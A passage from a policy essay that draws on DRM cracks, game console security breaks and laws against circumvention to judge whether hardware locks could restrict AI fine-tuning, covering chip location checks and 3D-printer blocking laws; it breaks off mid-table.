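The film industry introduced AACS, a copy protection system for high-definition discs, in 2005. Less than a year after its designers published the details, somebody demonstrated an unlicensed decryption tool. The organisation behind AACS cancelled the leaked keys, but people kept extracting new ones. For Ultra HD discs, which launched in 2015, the organisation kept the design of the second version secret and required PC players to run the DRM inside Intel's SGX. Batori's *Full AACSess* reports that to play the discs on a PC, buyers needed Windows 10, an Intel processor from the 7th to the 10th generation and CyberLink's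 PowerDVD program.

The new system lasted much longer. In 2022, about seven years after the launch, *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (sgx.fail) reported extracting decryption keys for the discs, using a PC with an older Intel processor that lacked the latest security fixes. At a hacker conference in December 2023, Batori presented what the talk's abstract calls the first full compromise of the system and played a disc on an unapproved platform. Seven years is a good result for DRM on a consumer PC, although individual films may have leaked by other routes in that time.

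The researchers' attack relied partly on CyberLink's business decision to let PowerDVD run on outdated PCs. Intel had repeatedly fixed flaws in SGX, and remote attestation lets a company refuse any PC without the fixes. But the fixes came as firmware updates, which many people find hard to install, and PC makers took almost two months on average to release them. CyberLink accepted outdated PCs because refusing them all would have turned away paying customers. The researchers expected it to continue even after they told it about the problem. A developer who released encrypted weights to home computers would face the same choice, and the key could be extracted on any outdated PC that the developer accepted.

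Support for the discs on PCs ended for a different reason. Intel left SGX out of its 11th-generation Core processors and all later ones, and it confirms that PCs with these chips cannot play Ultra HD Blu-rays. CyberLink's *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advises people who want to keep watching their discs to stay with older processors and to check that any update to Windows or Intel's drivers still supports SGX before installing it.

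CyberLink later removed Ultra HD Blu-ray playback from PowerDVD in an update of 25 January 2024, according to whatever_gong82's forum post *Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray support*. People who had bought the disc, the drive and the software could no longer use them together on a new PC, while anyone with an unprotected copy of the film could still play it.

Encrypted weights that depended on a similar feature could stop working in the same way. They might also depend on a server that the chip maker eventually closes. Intel shut down its older attestation service for SGX on 2 April 2025 and told companies to move to one of its newer ones. If a model had relied on the older service and its developer had already gone out of business, nobody would have been left to make the change.

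### How much delay a training limit needs

Copy protection that lasts twelve weeks gives a game publisher nearly all the benefit of permanent protection. A training limit may have to last much longer, because unlocked weights remain usable indefinitely. How much a delay helps depends on how quickly a model becomes less dangerous.

The table shows what share of the total harm a delay would prevent under three simple assumptions. They are illustrations, not forecasts.

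| Harm that people could do with the unlocked model | Prevented by a 3-month delay | Prevented by a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same for five years, then stops | 5% | 20% |
| Halves every year | 16% | 50% |
| Halves every six months | 29% | 75% |

If the harm stays the same for years, a lock as short-lived as Denuvo achieves very little. The harm could even grow if people find better ways to fine-tune the same weights.

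There is a good case for the more hopeful rows, at least for some dangers. Suppose that a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. If its safeguards hold for six months, software companies can use it in that time to find and repair flaws in their products. When somebody removes the safeguards, fewer flaws will be left to attack. For this kind of danger, safeguards that are certain to fail could still be well worth having. The argument is weaker where a defence takes years to build, such as a new vaccine factory, and it fails if the defenders don't use the time.

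Publishers can also repeat the delay by locking each new game, so one lock failing early doesn't ruin their business. A developer could do the same with each new model. If every lock lasted six months, people who wanted to remove the safeguards would always be about six months behind. But this works only if the locks fail separately. After crackers found the hypervisor bypass, Pragmata lost its protection before it went on sale. If many developers relied on the same protected area in the same graphics cards, a single break could end the delay for models they had not yet released.

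### AI and the cost of reverse engineering

Breaking a lock starts with reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions without the maker's help. This has always required rare skills and a lot of patience, and both are becoming easier to get. Maderix's work with Claude on Apple's Neural Engine is only indirect evidence of this, because that chip had no real lock on training. It isn't clear whether AI contributed to voices38's faster pace.

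The cost test suggests that cheaper reverse engineering would matter most for locks that interest only a few hundred people, such as one on a specialised model or an unusual chip. Suppose AI cuts the one-off cost of a break from $100,000 to $10,000. With 500 users, the cost per user falls from $220 to $40. With 10,000 users, it falls only from $30 to $21, and locks on popular products were already worth breaking. Designers could rely on a lack of interest in niche products in the past, but they probably can't for much longer.

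AI also helps defenders. A company like Irdeto can use it to look for weaknesses before a game comes out and to write updates faster. A chip maker can use it to look for weaknesses before manufacturing a chip, but it can't rewire chips it has already sold, and attackers can examine those chips again with each better model. Physical attacks should get cheaper more slowly, since AI can explain how to modify a circuit board but the owner still has to buy the equipment and do the soldering.

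## What game console security shows

Game consoles are the best-documented attempt to secure a device against its owner. Hackers attack a console's security for years and usually publish what they find. The console maker chooses the chips, writes the operating system and approves every game, so it can build the strongest security it can afford. Film studios and game publishers, by contrast, mostly have to protect files on computers that other companies designed.

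### Why consoles have locks

Companies often sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back from games. If a company loses $50 on each console and earns $10 on each game, a customer has to buy five games before the company recovers its loss, and it never recovers the loss on a customer who copies every game. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, a conference report by the firmware company 3mdeb, names Sega as the best example of a maker whose survival depended on stopping piracy. Prado's *Breaking the console* reports that enthusiasts found a way to run copied games on Sega's Dreamcast from ordinary recordable CDs.

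Console owners have the device at home for years, can open it, and can save a lot of money by defeating the lock that blocks pirated games. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a 2019 talk about the security of Microsoft's Xbox One, Tony Chen said that hackers had modified every earlier console since the first Atari to play pirated games.

A graphics card maker earns its profit when it sells the card, so it has less reason than a console maker to restrict what customers do with it. If the law required it to restrict fine-tuning, it would probably do little more than comply.

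### How five consoles fell

The table lists when outsiders first publicly showed that they could run games or other software without the maker's approval. A design weakness is a flaw in the plan, while an implementation weakness is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. A physical fault is an error that the attacker causes by disturbing the chip.

| Console | Launch | First public break | Kind of weakness | What could fix it |
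|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Design | New hardware |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 2006 | Design and implementation; a physical fault in 2011 | Updates for the main software flaws, new hardware for the physical fault |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Implementation | New hardware |
| Switch | 2017 | 2018 | Implementation | New hardware |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | 2013 | March 2026, after a partial break in 2024 | Physical fault | New hardware |

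Intel and Nvidia would not share the designs of the original Xbox's two main chips, so Microsoft had to put the security system outside them, where owners could eavesdrop on it (Copetti describes the negotiations). In 2002 the researcher Andrew Huang used custom-built equipment and physical access to the circuit board to document how the system worked.

The Switch had a programming error in its unchangeable Boot ROM. Kate Temkin and a group called ReSwitched disclosed it in 2018, about a year after the launch. Exploiting it required physical access to the console but almost no equipment. Nintendo could not repair the millions of consoles it had already sold, but it fixed the error in a later version of the chip.

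The PlayStation 3 lasted longer, although Sony had made a basic mistake in every signature on its critical software. The hacker group fail0verflow revealed the mistake in December 2010. George Hotz then published Sony's private signing key, which let anyone sign software that the console would accept. Sony sued Hotz and later settled, but could not easily revoke the key because the console's root of trust relied on it.

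### How Microsoft designed the Xbox One

Chen's team assumed that the owner controlled everything outside the main processor. An owner can replace the hard drive, connect equipment that imitates it, and read or alter the signals on every pin of the processor. The circuits inside the processor are much harder to reach. 3mdeb explains that modifying them in a 28-nanometre chip would cost more than a pirate could hope to gain. The team therefore trusted only the processor and treated all data from the disc drive, hard drive, flash storage and working memory as suspect.

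Much of the design follows from that decision:

- A small security processor controls secure boot. It records a hash of each stage, much as a PC's TPM does, and uses fuses to reject old versions.
- Each start-up stage can use only the keys it needs. The most important key is available to the Boot ROM and to nothing that runs later, so someone who takes over the operating system doesn't get it.
- The processor decrypts a game, then encrypts it with a different key before putting it in memory. Reading the memory chips does not reveal the game.
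- The main system files are read-only, and an update replaces them whole. Turning the console off and on again returns it to a state that Microsoft has approved.

Microsoft also planned for some of these protections to fail. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, explains that the kernel, the hypervisor and the system firmware were each protected separately, with keys that changed over time. Someone who broke one version could not use that break to decrypt or run the next. Prado mentions public work from 2024 that broke into the kernel of SystemOS, one part of the software on the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series. Microsoft could respond to such a break with an update. Because it could not replace the Boot ROM, it kept that code very small and surrounded it with defences against physical interference.

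According to 3mdeb, the team wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Anyone who expected to copy fewer than ten games would then save money by buying them. The team did not try to make the console unbreakable, and it excluded attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on chip laboratory tools. The goal makes most sense as a cost for each pirate. A laboratory could spend a million dollars studying the chip without defeating the design, as long as its discovery didn't give everyone else a cheap attack.

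Intel and AMD treat physical attacks on their server TEEs as out of scope, but AMD helped Microsoft build a game console chip designed from the start to resist them, and the chip did so for more than a decade. This is encouraging for people who want to put training limits in hardware.

### The break of March 2026

At the RE//verse conference in March 2026, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated the first public break of the Xbox One's hardware security. The console went on sale in November 2013, so the protection had lasted about 12 years and 4 months. The break gives full control of the console, from the Boot ROM to the hypervisor, according to TechSpot, and Microsoft cannot fix it with an update.

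Gaasedelen's break is hard to use, however, because an owner has to modify the console's hardware in several ways. Pure Xbox doubts that ordinary owners would want to try. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the break impractical on a large scale and expects it to help researchers and people who preserve old games more than pirates. The break works only on the 2013 model. Nobody has shown that it affects the later Xbox One S or One X, and a commenter on Hacker News says that Microsoft built more protection against such attacks into later chips.

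Every 2013 console has the same weakness, but owners can't remove the lock just by downloading a program. Somebody could make the work easier by selling a ready-made circuit board. Dozens of such boards appeared for the first PlayStation within a year of its launch. A ready-made board would also lower each owner's cost, perhaps to below $600. By 2026 the weakness hardly mattered to Microsoft, which had replaced the Xbox One with the Xbox Series in 2020.

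Twelve years would be an excellent result for a training limit too, but people would want to fine-tune on an old graphics card for much longer than they would want to copy games for an old console.

### Why nobody broke it sooner

The design deserves a good part of the credit, as TweakTown reports that numerous attempts failed over the years. *Playstation 3 Hacking* compared devices from the 2000s and found a clear correlation between the quality of their security and the time it took to break them. The lightly protected Wii lasted one month, while the much better protected Xbox 360 lasted twelve months.

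Going unhacked for years is still weak evidence that a console's security is strong. The PlayStation 3 lasted four years despite a mistake in every signature. This may be partly because Sony originally let owners install Linux, an operating system on which they could run their own programs. *Playstation 3 Hacking* lists Linux or "homebrew" (software that owners write themselves) as the original motive for breaking most of the devices it compares, with piracy as a side effect. In a 2010 talk by the hacking group fail0verflow, which Justia has as a court exhibit, a speaker said, "We want to run our own code." The group said it attacked the console because Sony had removed Linux, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

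The timing fits this explanation only roughly. The Chaos Computer Club, which hosted the talk, said in its announcement that the first hacks came soon after Sony removed Linux. But the talk's slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (2010), place Hotz's first attack before the removal, though after Sony had launched a slimmer model without Linux. Hotz also used the permitted Linux system as his starting point. Lecture slides from the University of Arizona describe the idea that Linux kept hackers away as speculation, which seems fair. Allowing Linux may have meant that fewer people wanted to attack the console, but it may also have made the attack easier for those who did.

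Microsoft found a safer way to give owners a similar freedom. The owner of any Xbox One or Xbox Series console can switch it to a developer mode that runs their own programs. The fee was $20 when Input published *Microsoft almost killed one of Xbox's best features*. The console can't play shop-bought games in this mode, as Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* explains. Many owners use it for emulators, programs that run games written for older consoles. Microsoft has banned people for running emulators in normal mode but tolerated them in developer mode, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has begun issuing bans for Xbox Series X|S emulator use*. Jason Ronald, a Microsoft manager, defended the mode as support for independent developers (quoted in TechRadar's *Xbox dev mode isn't going anywhere, despite emulation concerns*).

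The evidence that developer mode protected the Xbox One is mostly indirect. One Hacker News reader recalls a Microsoft developer describing the mode as a deliberate deterrent to hackers, but that is hearsay. Microsoft also opened the mode to ordinary consoles only in 2016, so it can't explain the console's security in its first two years. Still, the hackers' statements make it plausible that the mode removed a common motive for hacking the console.

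This compromise would be hard to copy in a training limit. Microsoft could let owners run their own programs without letting them copy games, because those are different activities. But someone who can run any program on a graphics card can also fine-tune a model on it. The closest equivalent would be a narrow limit that allowed nearly all fine-tuning and blocked it only for a few dangerous models. Most hobbyists would then have no reason to attack the limit, and it would be much easier to defend politically.

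The Xbox One also had few games that people couldn't play elsewhere. Another commenter on Hacker News argues that pirates and cheaters could use a PC instead, and that Microsoft's best protection was that nobody cared enough to hack the console. This is only an opinion, and Gaasedelen and others clearly did care. But a pirate does gain little by unlocking a console if the same games are easier to copy on a PC.

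The last incentive is access to online services. Prado notes that an owner who modifies a PlayStation 4 loses access to the PlayStation Network, which many players value more than the freedom to run other software. Sony threatened owners with the same loss in 2026 after hackers published a jailbreak for nearly every version of the PlayStation 5's software. The jailbreak took less than a minute to use and worked on most new consoles in shops, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026).

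In mid-October Sony cut off consoles that hadn't installed its latest update. Their owners lost normal access to the online shop and some functions for saved games, and could have trouble using games they had already bought (Frank (2026), in *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?*). Sony released four more updates between 21 October and 3 December, and told players they needed one of them for Grand Theft Auto 6. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) quotes a hacker, whom Sony had paid $50,000 for reporting a flaw, warning owners not to install further updates.

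The number of owners who chose to stay offline is unknown, but some evidently did. According to Barr's *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (2026), attacks on the PlayStation 5 intensified after Sony announced that it would stop making game discs by 2028. Prado says the PlayStation 5 and the Xbox One have similar kinds of protection, including secure boot, encryption and hypervisors. The difference in their security records therefore suggests that incentives matter, although Microsoft may also have built its version better.

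Barr thinks most players lack the time or patience to modify a console. Sony can tolerate the few who do. It has shipped over 100 million PlayStation 5s, so if one owner in a thousand unlocked theirs, it would lose game sales on about 100,000 consoles and keep the rest of its business. A regulator could not so easily tolerate the same rate of evasion and, unlike Sony, has no online service to withhold from people who fine-tune offline.

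### What $600 would buy against fine-tuning

Microsoft could estimate the value of breaking its console's lock because pirates gained free games, which sold for about $60 each. The value of unrestricted fine-tuning varies far more. A hobbyist may want a chatbot that imitates a favourite author or refuses fewer requests, and might value that at a few hundred dollars. A company may want to adapt a model to its confidential records and sell the result. A state may want a model for its military or intelligence services, and would pay a great deal to avoid needing a foreign company's permission.

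A lock that costs $600 to break would deter many hobbyists, though some would try anyway because they enjoy the challenge. For a company or a state, $600 would be a trivial expense. Physically unlocking 1,000 graphics cards would cost $600,000, which might matter to a company that wanted to train a large model. But a company that only wanted to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model would need to unlock only one card.

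All of this assumes that the owner has no easier way to train. As with copy protection, the price of the alternatives caps what anyone will pay to break a limit:

most an owner will pay = the smaller of (value of the training, cost of the cheapest alternative)

The next table applies this to three owners, with invented values for the training. The alternative is an ordinary PC that has no limit and can do the same job.

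| Owner | Value of the training | Most they would pay if every device had a limit | If an unrestricted PC costs $2,000 | If they already own one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| Company | $200,000 | $200,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| State | $50 million | $50 million | $2,000 | $0 |

If every device had a limit, raising the cost of breaking the lock from $600 to $10,000 would still not stop the company. If the company could buy a PC with no limit for $2,000, it would break a lock that cost $600 to break, but it would buy the PC if breaking the lock cost $10,000. The stronger lock would appear to work perfectly, but it would add only $1,400 to the company's cost. Once breaking the lock costs more than buying the PC, strengthening the lock further does not raise the company's cost.

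The last column is closest to the present situation. Many people who want to fine-tune a model already own a PC with a suitable graphics card and no training limit. They would have no reason to attack a limit on a new phone or graphics card, so the limit might last for decades without preventing any training.

Alternative hardware helps a console maker but hurts a regulator. When pirates copied games on a PC instead of the Xbox One, the console stayed secure and Microsoft kept its income from other customers. But restricting one graphics card doesn't prevent a forbidden model from being trained if the owner can use another card.

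The $600 goal is also less effective for AI training because the results can be shared. Each person who wants to play copied games on an Xbox One has to modify a console, but one person can pay $600 to unlock a graphics card, use it to remove a model's safeguards, and publish the modified model. If 10,000 people download it, the cost is 6 cents per person.

Breaks may also be getting easier to find. In October 2026, the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid published a break for Nintendo's Switch 2, made with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that Hajhamid believes is the first of its kind. The break needed only software, including a game that Nintendo then removed from its online shop, and its effects disappeared when the console lost power. Nintendo blocked it with an update on 10 November, 19 days after publication (Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only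 Exploit*).

The Switch 2 case is better evidence than the work on Apple's Neural Engine that AI helps people break locks, because the Switch 2 had a real lock on unapproved software. In *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, Barr (2026) suggests that even people who can't program can now use AI to break into their devices. The Switch 2 case is a poor example of that because Hajhamid is an expert.

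### One console or every computer

A console maker needs one successful design per generation. Microsoft controlled the chip and system software of every Xbox One and could apply what it learned to the next model. It didn't need Sony's consoles to be secure, because breaking the PlayStation 4's security did not let anyone copy games on an Xbox.

A training limit would have to cover every device that can do the forbidden training, whoever made it. For fine-tuning, that includes graphics cards from several companies, Apple's computers, recent phones and many machines already in use. If there were 20 separate designs, each with an independent 90% chance of resisting attack for ten years, the chance that all 20 would last would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. Makers could share a security component to reduce the number of designs they had to defend, but one successful attack on it could then work on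 every device that used it.

Some makers are also moving away from the closed console. Microsoft's next Xbox, Project Helix, will combine console and PC gaming, and Barr warns that it could be easier to modify than the PlayStation 5. Microsoft can accept that risk if the combination sells more games.

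## Laws that require locks or forbid removing them

Most makers of graphics cards, phones and laptops have little commercial reason to stop their customers from training AI models, but a law could require them all to build in a limit. It could also forbid owners from removing the limit, or forbid anyone from supplying tools for removing it. Legislators have tried both approaches, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI.

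### The American ban on breaking digital locks

The main US law against removing locks is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Denuvo invoked against voices38. It forbids anyone to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even at home and even if they never copy the work. It also forbids making, selling or distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention.

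A copyright holder can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each illegal tool. If a court counted every copy of a program as a separate tool, someone who sold 10,000 copies would owe at least $2 million. People who break the law wilfully and for financial gain also risk up to five years in prison for a first offence. Someone who removes a lock at home and tells nobody is unlikely to face any penalty, so in practice the law mostly restrains the people who make circumvention tools.

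Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, exempts certain uses from the first ban. One exemption adopted in October 2024 lets owners of phones and tablets bypass locks to run apps they have lawfully obtained. If Apple started rejecting apps that train models, an American iPhone owner could probably rely on this exemption to install one anyway. It doesn't cover desktop PCs or graphics cards, and the Copyright Office has refused to extend it to game consoles.

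Another exemption covers good-faith security research, so a researcher could look for flaws in a training limiter on their own card. It wouldn't cover an owner who removed the limiter just to fine-tune a model. The exemptions generally don't permit anyone to distribute tools for removing locks, so an owner may have the right to remove a lock but no lawful way to get a program that does it.

In 2024 the Copyright Office also considered an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, and recommended against it. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies that control access to models on their own servers and can close a researcher's account, not from section 1201. That reasoning would not apply well to encrypted weights on a researcher's own PC, where the lock itself would be the obstacle.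 The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Whether a training limit would qualify

Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, and a limit that only restricts training doesn't guard one. The law covers a lock only if people need the copyright holder's authority, for instance in the form of a key, to access the work behind it.

American courts have disagreed about how broadly this applies. Lexmark, a printer company, sued a maker of chips that let other companies' toner cartridges pass its printers' check. A federal appeals court ruled against Lexmark in 2004 because anyone who bought the printer could already read its program, so the check controlled use of the printer rather than access to the program. The same year, in a case about garage door openers, another appeals court ruled that circumvention is illegal only if it has some connection to copyright infringement. But in 2010 the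 appeals court that covers California rejected that requirement in a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically. Nvidia, AMD and Apple are all based in California and would probably prefer to sue there.

The table applies these rulings to the main kinds of training limit. Its answers are interpretations, because no court has ruled on such a limit.

| Limit | What the lock guards | Would section 1201 apply? |
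|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | The model file | Yes, if copyright protects the weights, which is unsettled |
| A limiter inside signed firmware or a signed driver | The maker's program, which is copyrighted | Probably, at least in California |
| A compute meter in the chip's circuits | The chip's ability to calculate | Probably not |

Copyright may not protect model weights, because US law requires a human author and a training program sets the weights without anyone choosing their values. A developer could strengthen its position by encrypting ordinary copyrighted software together with the weights. A chip maker could similarly strengthen its position by putting the limit in firmware. The Copyright Office already treats the locks on phone firmware as covered by the ban on bypassing locks, which is why phone owners needed an exemption.

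European law has similar gaps. Article 6 of the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive requires member states to protect technical measures that prevent unauthorised use of copyrighted works. Works that are only computer programs fall under a separate, narrower directive, which targets people who circulate circumvention tools or hold them for commercial purposes. In a 2014 case about devices that let Nintendo consoles run unlicensed software, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law protects a console's locks only if they are proportionate. It told national courts to consider whether other locks would interfere less with lawful uses. A limiter that blocked all fine-tuning to protect one company's copyright would probably be hard to justify under that test.

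In 2024 the same court ruled that an add-on for Sony's PlayStation Portable didn't infringe a game's copyright. The add-on changed values that the game kept in memory while running, but left the program's code alone. Someone who sold a tool that reset a limiter's running count might make the same argument, though the ruling didn't deal with circumvention.

A legislature could protect training limits without relying on copyright law. The US Clean Air Act forbids anyone to knowingly remove a car's pollution controls, and forbids companies to sell parts whose main effect is to defeat them. A law on training limits could copy that wording. This would settle whether the ban applied, but the government would still have to find the people who broke it.

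### How a radio rule locked routers

Around 2015, a US rule on Wi-Fi routers led at least one large company to lock its products more tightly than the regulator needed. Some routers had interfered with weather radar near airports, so in 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for devices that use the 5-gigahertz band. Manufacturers had to stop users from changing a router's software in ways that made it transmit on forbidden frequencies or at too high a power.

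Many enthusiasts replace their router's firmware with an open-source version to get security fixes or extra features. In guidance issued in March 2015, the FCC asked manufacturers to explain how they prevented the installation of third-party firmware, and named DD-WRT, a popular version, as an example. After an outcry, the FCC removed that wording in November and said it only wanted to protect the radio settings.

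By then manufacturers had to choose how to comply. The cheapest way was to block all firmware they hadn't signed, and TP-Link, one of the largest router makers, did this on routers for the US market. Linksys instead worked with a chip maker and open-source developers to keep the radio settings separate, so that owners of some models could still replace the rest of the firmware.

In August 2016 TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC investigation into routers whose settings let users exceed the approved transmission power. The FCC had earlier prompted TP-Link to block third-party firmware, but the settlement committed the company to work with chip makers and open-source developers on letting owners install it again.

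Linksys's compromise was possible because a router's radio is a separate part with few settings. A graphics card has no separate part that does only training. If a law made manufacturers liable for forbidden training on their cards, they would have a strong reason to take TP-Link's first approach and block all software they hadn't approved.

### 3D printers that must refuse to print guns

In 2026 three US states considered bills that would require 3D printers to check each design and refuse to print gun parts. This requirement is closer to a training limit than the router rules were. The bills passed in New York and California but failed in Washington State.

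New York's governor signed the state's law on 3D-printed guns on 27 May as part of the state budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the definitions. A printer must not start any job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it wouldn't produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law also covers machines that carve objects out of solid material. The state may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, to help companies develop the algorithms.

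The sales ban in New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) could start as late as three years after the law takes effect, and it may never start. The state has 90 days after the law takes effect to convene a group of experts, the group has a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. The ban begins a year after that. If everyone uses all the time allowed, it would start in the second half of 2029. If the experts decide that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules unless the experts later decide that it is.

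Governor Newsom signed the California bill, AB 2047, into law on 26 September (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026)). In the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the sales ban depends on a standard from ASTM International, a private body that writes industrial standards. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, the department has two years to issue guidance or rules, and the sales ban starts a year later. A standard found at the first check could lead to a ban by mid-2030. If ASTM hasn't published one by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never start.

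CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the California bill would have made it a crime to disable the block with the intent to make guns. Legislators dropped this provision in August, and the final law puts duties on sellers but does not make it an offence for owners to remove the block. New York's printer provisions also regulate sales. A court can fine members of the gun industry $5,000 for each printer they sell illegally, and anyone harmed by the sale can sue.

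Washington's bill made the greatest technical demands. Under Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), printers sold after July 2027 would have needed a block that could not be defeated "by a user with significant technical skill". The bill offered manufacturers three designs:

- The printer's firmware could screen every job.
- The printer could accept jobs only from one program, which would do the screening.
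- The printer could accept jobs from several approved programs, each of which would have to prove its identity.

Bills that require a block on 3D printers closely resemble proposals for limiting AI training to approved software. Washington's HB 2321 would have made it a felony for a company to sell printers without the block, but the bill died on 12 March (BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026)). The legislature instead passed HB 2320, which depends on a person's intent and has little effect on ordinary printing, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*.

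| State | What the bill required of the printer | Who faced penalties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Check every job, to standards not yet written | Sellers | Law since May 2026; ban expected in 2029 or later, if feasible |
| California | Check every job, if ASTM publishes a suitable standard | Sellers | Law since September 2026; ban possible around 2030 |
| Washington | Withstand a technically skilled user | Makers and sellers | Died in March 2026 |

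Sources disagree about whether the technology can work. A company that develops shape-matching software told the Associated Press that its method was ready to use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports the New York and California legislation but said "it's not going to work" because criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*).

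Blocking a 3D printer from making gun parts is easier than limiting AI training on a graphics card. The printer receives the complete design before it starts, and software can compare the shape with a library of known gun parts. A graphics card receives a stream of multiplications, and harmful fine-tuning may differ from harmless fine-tuning only in what the text means. Even for printers, legislators in New York and California weren't confident enough to require blocking without first asking whether it was possible.

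The two laws partly address the problem of old hardware. Both apply to sales by private individuals as well as shops, so once the bans start, it will be illegal to sell a second-hand printer that lacks the block. A law on graphics cards could do the same, making it harder to buy a used card without a limit, but people who already owned one could keep using it.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead require mechanisms that help officials locate chips. It is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to require these mechanisms on covered chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country. The requirement would cover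 only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", a condition similar to those in the printer laws.

The bill lists three main ways to check a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). First, inspectors can visit the site. Second, the company that runs the chips can certify that they are all there. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed this only for American companies and their subsidiaries that keep secure control of the chips. Third, a server at a known place can send the chip a signal, called a ping, and time the reply.

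Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the ping works. The chip signs its reply to prove its identity, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away, and nowhere in mainland China is that close. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay the signal from a nearby chip. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all. A slow or missing reply gives officials a reason to send an inspector, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

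The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)).

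Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he is one lawmaker recalling private conversations and he wants the bill to pass. But at the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require non-US cloud companies to prove where their chips were, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible.

The more serious doubts are about how much the checks would achieve. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University, found that location checks would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but also found significant shortcomings that the researchers think policymakers have neglected. It described the cost as feasible but "non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that favours the idea, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and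 run for several years.

CSET's preferred system combines pings with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A certified third party would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. One organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. Rehman, a blogger who favours stricter rules, says the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so an operator could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

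As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. The House committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Legislators expected to release the final text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

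Even if the bill passes, it will not limit training. A ping shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. A chip in an approved data centre would reply the same way whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The bill also states that it doesn't require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

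The duty applies to exports, so it wouldn't cover a gaming card bought in the United States by an American. It might cover some of the fastest gaming cards sold abroad, depending on how the final text defines the covered chips. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Whether home users would need a licence would depend on how that bill defines "advanced".

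### Bans with a threshold

Some proposals would restrict AI development directly, whoever owns the hardware. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, as Reason magazine reported in November. Such a ban could in principle apply to someone who built one of these systems at home. But it would rely on the threat of punishment, and enforcers would have the same difficulty finding out what people do on their own computers.

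The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that sets its limits in FLOP. The last column shows how long a good consumer card running continuously at 10^14 FLOP per second would take to reach each limit.

| Limit in MIRI's draft | FLOP | Time on one consumer card |
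|---|---|---|
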